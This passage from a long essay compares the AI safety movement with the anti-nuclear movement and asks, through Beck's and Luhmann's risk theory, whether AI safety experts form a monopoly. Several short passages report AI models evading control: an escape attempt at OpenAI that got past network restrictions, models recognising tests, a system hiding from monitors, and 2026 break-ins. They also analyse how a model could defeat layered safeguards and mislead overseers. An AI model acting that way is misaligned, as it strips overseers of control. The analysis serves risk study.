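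Critics had their best opportunity in 1979 at Gorleben, in Lower Saxony, where the nuclear industry wanted to store and reprocess spent fuel and bury the waste. The state government hired 20 scientists from several countries to examine the plan. Thompson (2003), who led their work on hazards, recalls in *Present Relevance of the Gorleben Hearing* that they had pay, office support and time to prepare. They then debated the industry's scientists, without lawyers, in front of the state premier, Ernst Albrecht. The hearing opened on March 28, the day of the accident at Three Mile Island.

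*Rede-Gegenrede* (1979), the record of the hearing by the industry association Deutsches Atomforum, includes Albrecht's decision. About 25 in every 10,000 West Germans died of cancer each year. Albrecht said routine emissions would raise this to 25.01 for people living nearby, or 25.06 on the critics' highest assumptions. He accepted that the centre could be safe, but only after major changes. For example, spent fuel would have to stay cool without working machinery, and the operator would need a plan to move dangerous material underground in a war.

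Albrecht nevertheless advised the federal government to drop the reprocessing plant. He said that much of the public was unconvinced and that the political parties were divided. He argued that because the dispute was about health risks and not competing interests, the views of people living nearby deserved special weight. His argument comes close to Beck's distinction between scientific and social rationality, although in the same speech Albrecht described the movement as a protest against the riskiness of life itself.

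Thompson credits the hearing, and the critics seem to have influenced the safety conditions, since Thompson's group had raised points that match Albrecht's objections to the storage plan and his concern about war. But Albrecht had found the plant feasible and rejected it on political grounds. The huge demonstration in Hanover during the hearing and the news from Pennsylvania probably influenced that decision at least as much as the hearing did.

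### Comparing the two movements

The AI safety movement depends on specialised knowledge at least as heavily as the anti-nuclear movement did. In 1972, sixty citizens' groups relied on one technical arm, and few people who sign a petition about superintelligence could evaluate a model. Nuclear critics could do more from outside the industry, however. The physics was public, anyone could buy a radiation detector, and Kendall could criticise a draft whose calculations were hard to follow but in print. Outsiders cannot examine an unreleased AI model in that way.

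AI safety also has closer ties to the industry than the anti-nuclear movement did. Many safety researchers work for frontier developers, whereas the Wyhl lawyers struggled to find any qualified scientist who would speak for them. Still, personal ties discouraged some criticism of the nuclear industry too. In their introduction to *Risk Society*, Lash and Wynne describe sheep farmers in north-west England who, after Chernobyl, suspected that some of the contamination on their hills came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant. Many hesitated to say so because relatives and friends worked there. A safety researcher whose friends work at a developer may hesitate for the same reason.

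In 1975, neither side of the reactor dispute could cite a meltdown at an American commercial plant, so they were in a similar position to people now arguing about AI catastrophe. But engineers had data on the reactors' parts, and Three Mile Island soon provided a real test. AI has produced smaller accidents, such as the September escape at OpenAI, which engineers could analyse as an event tree. The tree would start with a model trying to reach the internet, then branch on whether the network restrictions stop it, whether the monitoring system detects it, and whether a person intervenes in time. At OpenAI, the restrictions failed but the monitoring worked.

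If each of those three barriers failed independently once in 100 attempts, all three would fail together once in a million. But the barriers are much less independent than pumps. A model able to get around the network restrictions may also be able to hide from the monitor and mislead the person reading the alarm. In the worst case, the chance that all three fail is close to one in 100. Rasmussen's team struggled with common-cause failures in machines that had no goals, while an AI safety case has to allow for a system that might be working against the safeguards. Von Hippel's doubt therefore applies even more strongly to any developer who calculates a tiny probability of losing control.

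Opponents of a reactor could also protest at its planned site. AI's nearest equivalent is the data centre, whose opponents mostly have local complaints. Wyhl's winegrowers had a local complaint too, about fog, but they and the physicists who feared meltdowns both demanded that the plant not be built. Stopping one data centre, however, may only move the computers to another town.

The two movements make a similar range of demands. American critics of nuclear power asked for lower operating power and better cooling, while others wanted no reactors at all. AI campaigners ask for everything from outside evaluations to a permanent ban. The nuclear critics did more to offer an alternative. In 1980 the Öko-Institut published a plan for running West Germany without oil or uranium, and the country took the word *Energiewende*, or energy transition, from its title. Narrower AI systems would be the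 equivalent if they could replace the most capable ones.

AI safety has had much easier access to official decisions than the anti-nuclear movement had. Sailer began his critique of the German study in 1980 and became chairman of the federal Reactor Safety Commission in 2002. Oeko-Institut's own history, *The 1960s and 1970s*, describes the institute's progress from "scientific rebel" to adviser of governments and industry. By contrast, the fear that AI could cause human extinction reached a British government summit within a year of ChatGPT's release. AI safety advocates had Hinton and Bengio on their side, so they never had the Wyhl lawyers' problem of finding experts whom officials would take seriously.

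### Companies that warn and keep building

The case that the two movements are alike is strongest in the details of particular safety claims. METR's dispute with Anthropic over the company's August risk report resembles the Lewis review in many ways. In each case, an organisation published a reassuring account of its own technology, and outsiders accepted the main conclusion or could not refute it, but showed that the organisation had told readers too little about the uncertainty. Lewis's group had a stronger position than METR, which needed an invitation from the company it was reviewing. A regulator appointed Lewis's group, partly in response to a congressman, and then told the regulator's own staff to correct past misuse of the study the group had reviewed.

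The first argument against the comparison is that the two industries have admitted different things. The AEC conceded in 1957 that a reactor accident could kill thousands, but it always added that such an accident was extremely unlikely. Official confidence depended on that assurance, so critics who undermined it threatened the industry. The heads of the leading AI companies have themselves signed a warning about the risk of extinction from AI, and they have kept building it. Critics who prove that advanced AI might kill everyone are proving what these companies' heads have already conceded, and developers don't need a licence that they could lose because of such proof.

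Worried insiders also took different paths. Pollard left nuclear work and helped its opponents, while Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, partly over safety, and started a competing developer. The physicists who made the atomic bomb are a closer precedent for the AI companies than the reactor industry is. Leo Szilard urged the American government to pursue the bomb because he feared Germany would get it first, and in 1945 he petitioned the president not to use it on Japan without warning. He thought the weapon was terrible but that letting someone else build it alone would be worse, and some AI developers reason similarly about AI. This comparison leaves open whom the companies' critics resemble.

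Critics outside the AI companies make AI safety look much more like the anti-nuclear movement, because they are disputing an industry's assurance. Amodei believes careful developers can make powerful AI safe. He is vouching for his industry's ability to control systems that do not exist yet, whereas nuclear officials vouched for existing reactors. Bengio, PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute dispute his claim, which puts them in roughly the same position as Kendall in 1974. Their task is harder than his was, since no one can look up the failure rate of a future system. Developers face the same difficulty, though, and they are the ones asking everyone else to accept the risk.

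AI safety still differs from the anti-nuclear movement in how experts relate to the public. In 1972 citizens' groups already opposed reactors and used the Union of Concerned Scientists to make their case, and the winegrowers at Wyhl were in court before their lawyers found scientists. AI safety has mostly developed in the opposite order, with researchers who identified the danger first and are now looking for a public that shares their concern. The two would be more alike if a trade union or a parents' association hired safety researchers to question a developer on its behalf, and chose the questions itself.

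## Whether AI safety has become an expert monopoly

AI safety researchers described the danger of losing control of AI before most people had thought about it, so everyone else at first relied on their account. Several critics argue that the field has since become an establishment, with its own funders, career paths and allies in government. If they are right, AI safety may now resemble the Atomic Energy Commission more than it resembles the people who questioned the commission at the reactor cooling hearings.

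### What a monopoly would require

Beck wrote that public criticism can become a "motor of expansion" for the science it attacks. AI safety has grown in a similar way. When researchers showed that models can recognise when they are being tested, they weakened the case for relying on existing tests and created work for people who could design better ones.

Beck described how engineering and the natural sciences absorbed criticism. It seems fair to infer that the critics would become an establishment themselves, though Beck did not write this, since somebody has to fill the new jobs and the critics know the subject. The Öko-Institut's scientists, for example, went from opposing ministries to advising them.

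An establishment is not necessarily a monopoly, though. Beck expected scientific monopolies to break up as experts contradicted one another in public. For AI safety researchers to hold a monopoly, they would have to control four things:

1. who counts as an expert, so that people the field rejects cannot get a hearing
2. the evidence, so that outsiders can neither produce their own nor check the field's
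3. official advice, so that governments hear only the field's view
4. the remedies under discussion, so that governments never consider measures the field dislikes

Influence over all four would not amount to a monopoly, because a determined opponent with a good argument can overcome influence but should not be able to overcome a monopoly.

### Who counts as an expert

Critics used to complain that the people warning about AI knew too little about it. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, compiled a chronology of public warnings from 2014 to 2018 and traced their effect on policy documents in the EU, Britain and the United States. Galanos calls the speakers "expanding experts", people with undoubted expertise in one field who make claims about another. Galanos's later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, gives Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk as examples.

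The 2019 article found an "overall absence of experts" on AI in these debates and recommended bringing them into policymaking. "Absence" is slightly overstated, since Stuart Russell, who had co-written the standard textbook on AI, was one of Hawking's co-authors on a warning published in *The Independent* in May 2014. But newspapers did prefer a famous physicist, and AI safety researchers had little say in that.

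The complaint became much weaker in 2023, when Hinton and Bengio began warning about extinction. Galanos places Hinton's role in an older rivalry. One school of AI programmed explicit rules, and its members often criticised talk of existential risk. Hinton's school trained neural networks, and for years its members avoided the label "AI". Their method has since been so successful that people now use "AI" and "neural networks" almost interchangeably. Hinton's authority came from decades of work on neural networks and did not depend on AI safety researchers.

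The field has more control over its own recruits. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share moral convictions and methods of producing knowledge. Many members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, or from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

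Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a university club and reads *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The student decides to work on risks from AI, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading papers on the AI safety community's forums. The student chooses each step freely, but the same community supplies the books, the career advice and much of the later reading.

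Wealthy donors pay for much of this. In Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed said the study began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was financing the field through the FTX Future Fund. Some computer science professors used its grants to buy themselves out of teaching for a term. Ahmed said they saw the grants as ordinary research money and did not ask what ideas the fund was promoting. The fund dissolved when Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt, but the field kept growing.

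*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, takes from Ahmed's study the warnings that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and could become a monoculture. Both warnings are plausible, but the study cannot show that AI safety is unusually closed, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine rival communities in depth. People in other specialist fields, such as particle physics and tax law, also share jargon, employers and friends.

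The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Jenna Burrell, one of the editors, told Hendrix that papers about power in AI had been struggling to find a publisher, and that the contributors helped review one another's work. Computer science reviewers may well have been too protective of their field, but authors who share a complaint and review each other's papers run some of the same risk of insularity that they see in AI safety.

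Cremer and Kemp (2024) make the broader charge in *Democratising Risk* that existential risk research is elitist. They use the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. Almost any scientific advisory committee fits that definition, so their details about the field's location and funding are more telling. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and its institutions have received hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists, some of whom also advise the institutions they fund.

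Cremer and Kemp had both worked in the field, and their experience supports both sides. When they released an earlier version of their paper in 2021, Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had lost friends and collaborators over whether to publish it, and that some people had feared for their institutions' funding. Yet the 2024 version appeared in an anthology edited at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the field's main institutes. The field's donors and senior members can evidently make it hard for people who depend on them to criticize it. They have much less power over someone like Yann LeCun, whose reputation and income came from elsewhere.

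Outsiders can also gain standing within the field without a professor's approval. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual world outside the universities, which let them avoid academia's problems but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. Yudkowsky, who has no degree, became influential largely by writing online. However, the readers who decide which posts deserve attention mostly share the forum's assumptions. The field controls many of its own jobs and grants, but it does not control whom the public or governments accept as an expert on AI.

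### Who holds the evidence

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and found that about 3% worried most about existential risk. They argue that people should be sceptical of anyone with a political or financial stake in the technology they are assessing. They also draw on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who argued that those closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. For example, an engineer who has seen a missile guidance system fail in testing may doubt it more than the officer who ordered it.

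The rule about stakes applies to nearly everyone in the dispute. Developers earn money from AI. A safety researcher is more likely to get a grant if the danger seems serious, and a university researcher working on medical AI has reason to prefer that the public not fear it. The rule therefore favours neither side, but it is still a reason to ask for evidence that others can check.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain. Their published results don't really test this, because they don't compare researchers by how closely they work with frontier models. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities, while companies build the most capable systems, so many respondents may not have worked closely with those systems. In one comparison, 25% of the British public but only 5% of the researchers answered "don't know"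 when asked what companies should be allowed to use as training data. That probably shows only that more of the researchers had an opinion.

Most of the researchers also thought that the technology industry has too large a role in setting priorities for AI research, a result more relevant to monopoly. Safety researchers outside the companies also depend on the industry. Like their critics, they can test models that the public can use or download, but they need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, as METR did at Anthropic.

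*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes requiring researchers to share their data and other materials and disclose adversarial test results, so that outsiders can challenge their claims. This would help outsiders check an experiment on a downloadable model, but an independent researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement with a developer could not follow the rule without breaking the agreement.

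Public evaluators reduce this dependence somewhat. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with public money, so no developer can threaten its budget, but it still relies on developers' cooperation to see models before release. It also recruits from the small pool of people who know how to do the work. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Paul Christiano, the first head of AI safety at a similar institute in the United States, had led alignment research at OpenAI. These institutes can check a developer's tests, but their staff may share many of the assumptions behind those tests.

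Anyone with the skill and a modest budget can repeat much of what AI safety researchers publish about public models, so these researchers do not control the evidence. Frontier developers come much closer to controlling what anyone can learn about unreleased models.

### Who advises governments

The case that AI safety had become an expert monopoly looked strongest at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain's government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, the discussion covered four kinds of risk: misuse of AI, unexpected capabilities, "rogue AI", and the effects of spreading AI through society. Loss of control was its own category, while bias, unemployment, disinformation and the concentration of wealth were all grouped under the last.

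Britain invited a wider group of countries to the summit than usual. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia, the Philippines and China attended, none of which belonged to the rich countries' main forums on AI. Most of the campaign groups that came to London for the summit were not invited, so they met at the British Library instead. A few critics of the industry did attend, including the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which study AI's effects on society.

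The American vice president, Kamala Harris, put the critics' case in a speech at the US embassy on the first day. If an elderly man loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, is that not "existential for him"? The excluded groups therefore had an ally in one of the most powerful governments at the summit. CSIS reports that the delegates considered existing systems relatively easy to control and not an existential risk, so they did not simply adopt the most alarming view either.

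Later summits dropped "safety" from their titles. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and invited about a thousand people, including many more campaigners and businesses than before. Harris's successor, JD Vance, told them he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. India called the February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. If AI safety researchers controlled official advice in 2023, they had lost that control by February 2025.

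Experts kept an important channel to governments in the International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at Bletchley. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that the British government commissioned the 2026 edition and that the AI Security Institute houses its secretariat. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of its advisory panel.

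The nominated panel is a weaker safeguard than it may seem, because its members give only technical feedback. A sceptical government can nominate a sceptic, but that person cannot block a chapter. The writers decide what the report says, and the chair, Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for it, is one of the best-known people warning that AI could cause human extinction.

Bengio and colleagues' list of contributors is a better answer to the charge of monopoly. The writers include Sayash Kapoor, who has argued with Arvind Narayanan that AI is a "normal technology" and not a potential superintelligence. Narayanan is a senior adviser, as are the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, neither of whom comes from the safety movement. None of the 33 writers listed under the chair lists a frontier developer as an employer, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind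 all reviewed the text.

The list also gives Cremer and Kemp some support. They had named the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, as a channel through which existential risk scholars advise the British government. One of the report's writers works there, and the centre is also one of 30 "civil society" reviewers. The 30 include the Mozilla Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry, but no trade union.

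The critics also helped with a report that leaves out much of what they care about. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped these as separate topics to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, though it kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy. Bengio's reasons were that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the United Nations has its own scientific panel on AI. This division of labour is sensible if governments listen to both panels, and the second panel is also evidence against a monopoly.

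AI safety funders have bought access in Washington. Jacob Metcalf, who edited the *First Monday* issue with Burrell, told Hendrix that non-profits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships that place people in Congress. If each fellowship cost $200,000, that would pay for 50 fellows, or about one for every 11 members. Meta alone spent more than twice that $10 million on federal lobbying in 2024.

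The fellowships' achievements are hard to assess. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, examined an AI policy plan that a group of senators published in May 2024. The plan mostly concerned innovation but included a section on guarding against AI's risks, which is a fair sign that the fellowships had influence, though far short of control.

### Which remedies governments consider

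Cremer and Kemp's central argument is that a group can limit the remedies for a danger by how it defines the danger. They mainly analyse the field's best-known texts, beginning with two papers by Bostrom that other authors had cited 1,046 times. They find what they call a "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs. Transhumanists think humans could become, or give way to, beings with better lives. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, whoever enjoys it. Strong longtermists think people should often choose whatever has the best effect on the very distant future.

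Together, these beliefs can make preventing extinction seem more important than nearly any present concern. Cremer and Kemp quote an estimate that at least 10<sup>16</sup> people could live on Earth in the future. By that estimate, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive.

Bostrom also counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would then be in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that many people would agree. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men.

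The transhumanist survey is old and is weak evidence of who works in AI safety today. More importantly, people can oppose human extinction without holding any of the three beliefs, because extinction would kill everyone now alive. Cremer and Kemp accept this, and they want researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are desirable, so that people who disagree about utopia can still work on preventing disaster.

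Their criticism is stronger when they turn to remedies. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord called AI the largest source of existential risk over the next century. Cremer and Kemp note that he recommended research on making advanced AI safe rather than delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. *Future Proof*, a report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, repeated this advice to British policymakers. The definition could plausibly lead to such advice, because if never developing advanced technology is itself a catastrophe, a permanent halt looks like one too.

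This was a reasonable description of much of the field in 2021, but it no longer is. The Future of Life Institute has called for a ban on superintelligence, PauseAI wants a treaty, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop further development. Meanwhile, Anthropic's founders, who came from the same movement, are building frontier models, and Bengio tells safety-minded staff to leave companies like theirs. AI safety researchers now disagree about the most important remedy, so they can hardly be working together to keep it off the agenda.

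The field can still narrow the discussion in other ways. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start from the idea that AI safety covers any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They observe that many researchers and organisations instead discuss it mainly in terms of catastrophes from future systems. Under this narrower meaning, a fund for people whom software has wrongly refused benefits would not count as a safety measure. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* similarly argues that the culture Ahmed and colleagues described directs much research and policy towards the technical problem of alignment.

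Companies have also influenced which technical remedies succeed, because they have more reason to adopt one that improves a product than one that delays it. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Developers adopted it eagerly, partly because it made chatbots more helpful and polite. They did not adopt the six-month pause that other people worried about safety requested in 2023.

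Beck also wrote that scientists, who once broke taboos, could create new ones and close off remedies by presenting changeable arrangements as "objective constraints". O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of AI researchers thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, while 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. People who believe that nothing can stop a technology have little reason to discuss stopping it. But most of the respondents were ordinary AI researchers, so the safety movement is probably not the main source of the belief.

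Under the EU's AI Act, experts who mostly come from companies and standards bodies have considerable control over remedies. Unver explains in *From Technocracy to Democracy* that a company which follows approved technical standards for a high-risk system, such as hiring software, is legally presumed to have met the Act's requirements. Industry representatives and technical specialists dominate the committees that write these standards and settle questions such as how much human oversight is enough. Campaign groups often lack the money to take part. This looks more like expert control than anything AI safety researchers have achieved.

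### Whether the developers hold the monopoly

AI safety researchers have been very successful at changing how people describe AI, but much less successful at changing what companies build. Loss of control appears in the EU's code of practice and has its own section in the International AI Safety Report. But no organisation in the field can stop a training run at OpenAI or Anthropic, and in 2026 the companies' own managers decided when to pause and resume.

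The AI safety movement's failure to stop AI development does not prove that the movement is weak, because many of its members never wanted to stop development. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement before becoming one of its fiercest critics, told Hendrix that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of the same set of ideas. On this view, the movement helped to found the industry. DeepMind's founders did take superintelligence seriously long before most computer scientists, and Bankman-Fried's exchange invested about $500 million in Anthropic.

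Torres goes further and says that without these ideas, people would almost certainly not be discussing artificial general intelligence today. That is doubtful, because computer scientists had wanted to build machines with general intelligence since the 1950s, and companies with no connection to the movement also built larger language models once they became profitable. Sharing intellectual origins with Anthropic's founders also doesn't give a safety researcher at a university any authority over the company.

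Frontier developers come closer to passing the four-part test. They control most of the evidence about unreleased models and decide which remedies to apply. They also advise governments, which have taken up some of their proposals. They have the least control over who counts as an expert, since Bengio and Narayanan need no company's approval. But they can decide who gets to work with the most capable models, which increasingly determines who can speak about them from experience. Their monopoly is still incomplete, because the European Commission can demand documents and governments can employ their own testers.

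Beck feared a "feudalization" of knowledge, in which political and economic interests decide which of many uncertain findings count, and he also mentioned a flourishing "court science". This may be happening to safety researchers at AI companies. A safety team may do excellent and honest work and still be in this position if managers can use a reassuring result and ignore an inconvenient one.

In the Delphi study of 272 experts, participants judged AI users and the general public, who have the least control over these decisions, the most vulnerable to AI's risks. They gave developers and governing bodies the most responsibility for dealing with those risks. Beck would have recognised this asymmetry. Safety researchers inside a company are supposed to reduce it by arguing for caution, so their disputes with management are a good test of who has the power.

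Such a dispute arose at OpenAI soon after Bletchley. In July 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever had announced a team to work out by 2027 how to control AI more capable than people, and OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. He was one of the best-known safety researchers in the world, so newspapers reported his complaints, but he could not take the models with him when he left. He joined Anthropic, another frontier developer, to continue the research.

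## Where Beck's theory fits AI risk and where it does not

Beck's theory fits AI less well on three points. The first is what producers know. Beck wrote mostly about producers who did not know what they were risking, or pretended not to, but Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI concerned people who did know. The other two are whether a risk is a fact or a social definition, and how much people without scientific training know about it.

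### Whether a risk is a fact or a definition

Critics complain that Beck wavers between treating risks as physical facts, like lead in a child's blood, and treating them as whatever a society defines as risky. Alexander and Smith (1996), in *Social-Science and Salvation*, attribute this to his neglect of culture. They argue that culture influences how long a danger goes unnoticed, which may be years. In their view, people treat technology as sacred or profane and tell stories in which it brings salvation or damnation. They read *Risk Society* itself as an environmentalist manifesto full of apocalyptic imagery. Rustin, in *Incomplete Modernity*, had already remarked that Beck could have paid more attention to the "quasireligious" side of the risks he listed.

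Their criticism applies easily to AI. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in the 1960s, but the public took little notice until 2023. Much of the delay occurred because nobody had reason to fear the computers of 1965. But Amodei's essays, which describe both cures for most major diseases and disaster, do follow the pattern of salvation and damnation. This doesn't make the essays wrong, because real dangers such as floods also appear in the myths of many cultures.

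Beck (2000), in *Retorno a la teoría de la «sociedad del riesgo»*, answered that risks are both real and socially constructed. He argued that a danger's impact comes from industry and research, while people's knowledge of it depends on science, the media and their country's culture. One of his examples was BSE, or mad cow disease. Some Britons who died of the human form had been vegetarians in their last years, so the disease must have been developing unseen for at least that long. But shoppers could not decide whether to give up beef until scientists had suggested a link between beef and the disease and television had shown computer images of the protein responsible.

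This is a good reply, but Beck contradicted it in the same essay, where he wrote that a risk and its public definition are the same thing. If that were true, a risk nobody had recognised could not exist. Yet he also argued that risks grow fastest when nobody knows or wants to know about them, as pollution did in communist Eastern Europe. The easiest way to resolve the contradiction is to use "hazard" for what can hurt people and "risk" for what they believe and argue about it. Beck would probably have accepted something like this, since he complained in *Risk Society Revisited* that a strict constructivist cannot declare what really is or is not, which did not match his experience.

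The distinction between risk and hazard limits what a history of AI risk can prove. Bareis and colleagues describe how warnings of extinction entered policy. In 2024 Bengio became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice, and the Center for AI Safety helped to draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have created an oversight board but was vetoed by the governor. A critic can fairly conclude that a small network has been good at getting its definition into official documents. But the same people would have lobbied just as hard whether or not they were right, so this history is evidence about the risk and not about the hazard. The same goes for reassurance from developers, who would want to sell their models whether or not the models were safe.

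Such a history can, however, reveal whose evidence nobody sought. Suppose a panel estimates how likely a developer's staff are to stop a misbehaving system, but interviews only the engineers who designed the safeguards. Readers then have a reason to trust the estimate less until somebody has asked the people who work the night shift, whose answers could raise or lower it.

In *Risk Society and AI* (2025), one of the few papers to apply Beck to AI, Følstad and Brandtzaeg think his theory foreshadowed AI risk well, because AI's dangers cross borders, are hard to predict and have no clear culprits or victims. They take a different view of public opinion, which they say may not match "actual risk", so that people are sometimes too alarmed and sometimes too complacent.

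People can be wrong about a hazard, and Beck's distinction between impact and knowledge allows for this. But nobody can measure the gap between perceived and actual risk without knowing the actual risk. Statisticians can count deaths from road accidents, but they have no such count for human extinction. In practice, "actual risk" will then mean the estimate of whichever experts the speaker trusts, and Beck wanted to know who had chosen those experts.

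Følstad and Brandtzaeg's example shows how easily this can go wrong. They write that AI in universities has caused much concern but that recent research also indicates benefits. They cite a survey of students' opinions of ChatGPT, so they are correcting one perception with another. The benefits would not remove the concern anyway, since a student can find a chatbot helpful and still learn less.

Their practical proposal is better. They want an "open research commons", in which researchers and the wider community share questions, data and analyses about AI's effects on society. This would be a good way to find evidence that nobody has sought. They also hope it would increase public trust in AI by showing that people are studying the risks. But studying a risk does not reduce it, and the public would be sensible to wait for the results before trusting AI more.

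### Dangers that their makers foresee

In his Seoul lecture, Beck distinguished environmental and financial dangers, which he saw as side effects of modernization, from terrorism, which consists of "deliberate, intentional catastrophes". This distinction affects how people can estimate a danger. An insurer can estimate how often warehouses catch fire by accident, but an arsonist looks for a warehouse with no alarm. Beck noted that terrorists only need to target the residual risks that safety experts have set aside.

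Beck's theory fits AI only partly, because AI's developers have publicly warned of its danger, which the inventors of CFCs could not have done. *The Open Future and its Enemies* (2026), a book from the European social democratic think tank FEPS, opens by calling it a paradox that countries and corporations are racing to build AI superior to humans.

Asbestos is a closer match to AI than CFCs are. As Beck tells it, asbestos spread during the Second World War because it was effective, durable and cheap, and manufacturers later preferred to ignore medical warnings. They did not want anyone to fall ill and would have been delighted to learn that the fibres were harmless. AI developers would be just as pleased to learn that their systems could never escape control, so by this test an AI catastrophe would still be a side effect.

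Even so, AI developers differ from asbestos manufacturers because they are pursuing the property that makes their product dangerous, though they do not seek the harm. The damage asbestos fibres did to the lungs was not part of the material's value to customers, and builders could eventually switch to other fireproof materials. An AI system that can run a research project for weeks without supervision is valuable for much the same reason that it is hard to control.

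Beck's theory does little to explain why people would knowingly build something dangerous. Rustin thought Beck's account of modern society wrongly blamed a scientific way of thinking instead of capital. For AI, Rustin seems closer to the truth. Competition for customers and investors can explain why a company builds something its own chief executive has called dangerous, while ignorance cannot. But this explanation is incomplete, because governments are racing too, and Anthropic's founders say they are building powerful AI partly because less careful people otherwise would.

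The other difficulty is that the AI system people fear might itself act. Følstad and Brandtzaeg say that dangers in a risk society come from the uptake of technology rather than from "specific threat actors". That description fits the loss of jobs to automation, but it fits criminals using chatbots badly and a system that hides from its monitors even worse. In the break-ins of 2026, the models looked for weak points much as a burglar would, although nobody had told them to attack real companies.

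Whether AI risk needs a third category, alongside accidents and attacks, depends on what the category is for. Engineers could use one, because a side effect that behaves like an opponent calls for different precautions from either a leaking pipe or a human attacker. Like a human attacker, and unlike a leak, an AI system may look for another route when one is blocked. But engineers build the AI system and can inspect its internals, so they have at least some chance of finding the problem before the system acts.

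A third category could do harm in assigning responsibility if people used it to blame the machine. English law has a better model. The keeper of a tiger is generally liable for injuries it causes, even if the keeper was careful and meant no harm. The tiger's behaviour matters a great deal when designing the cage, but the keeper cannot use it as a defence in court.

### One person's risk and another's danger

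The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided the problem of intention by asking who decides. Kusche (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and/as Risk*, explains that Luhmann contrasted risk with danger rather than with safety. A possible loss is a risk to people who attribute it to their own decision and a danger to people who attribute it to something outside them, including somebody else's decision. For example, a driver who speeds past a school is taking a risk, while the children at the crossing are in danger.

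Beck defined danger as caused by nature and risk as caused by humans, so for him AI extinction would be a risk to everybody. Luhmann called a possible harm a risk to the people whose decision causes it and a danger to everyone else it affects. By his definition, AI extinction is a risk to the people who decide to train the most capable models and a danger to a nurse in Manila, though it would kill them all. Luhmann's definition is more useful here because a chief executive who warns that AI threatens all of humanity is right about who might die, but leaves out that very few of those people were asked whether to train the models.

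Luhmann's distinction also explains the appeal of saying that a competitor would build the system anyway. An executive who says this treats a catastrophe as an outside threat to the company, and so turns a risk into a danger. If every developer does the same, they will all feel endangered without feeling responsible, which is the psychology behind organized irresponsibility. Blaming the machine has a similar effect.

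Beck thought Luhmann had identified a crucial problem but left the main question of who has the right to make such decisions unanswered. That criticism seems fair. Luhmann's terms describe how people attribute a loss, but they cannot show that the executive is attributing it wrongly. Showing that would require finding out whether competitors would have gone ahead, and how much the company's own progress had sped them up.

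People endangered by others' decisions can protest, but Kusche thought such protest over AI was "not in sight" and unlikely while people discussed AI in terms of risk. Her reason depends on a distinction between ignorance that people can turn into a research problem and ignorance that they believe nobody can even specify. Police who do not know where next month's burglaries will happen can feed data on past burglaries into a program and send patrols to the likeliest streets. Opponents of nuclear power took the experts' disagreements as proof that nobody could specify what was unknown, and rejected the technology on principle.

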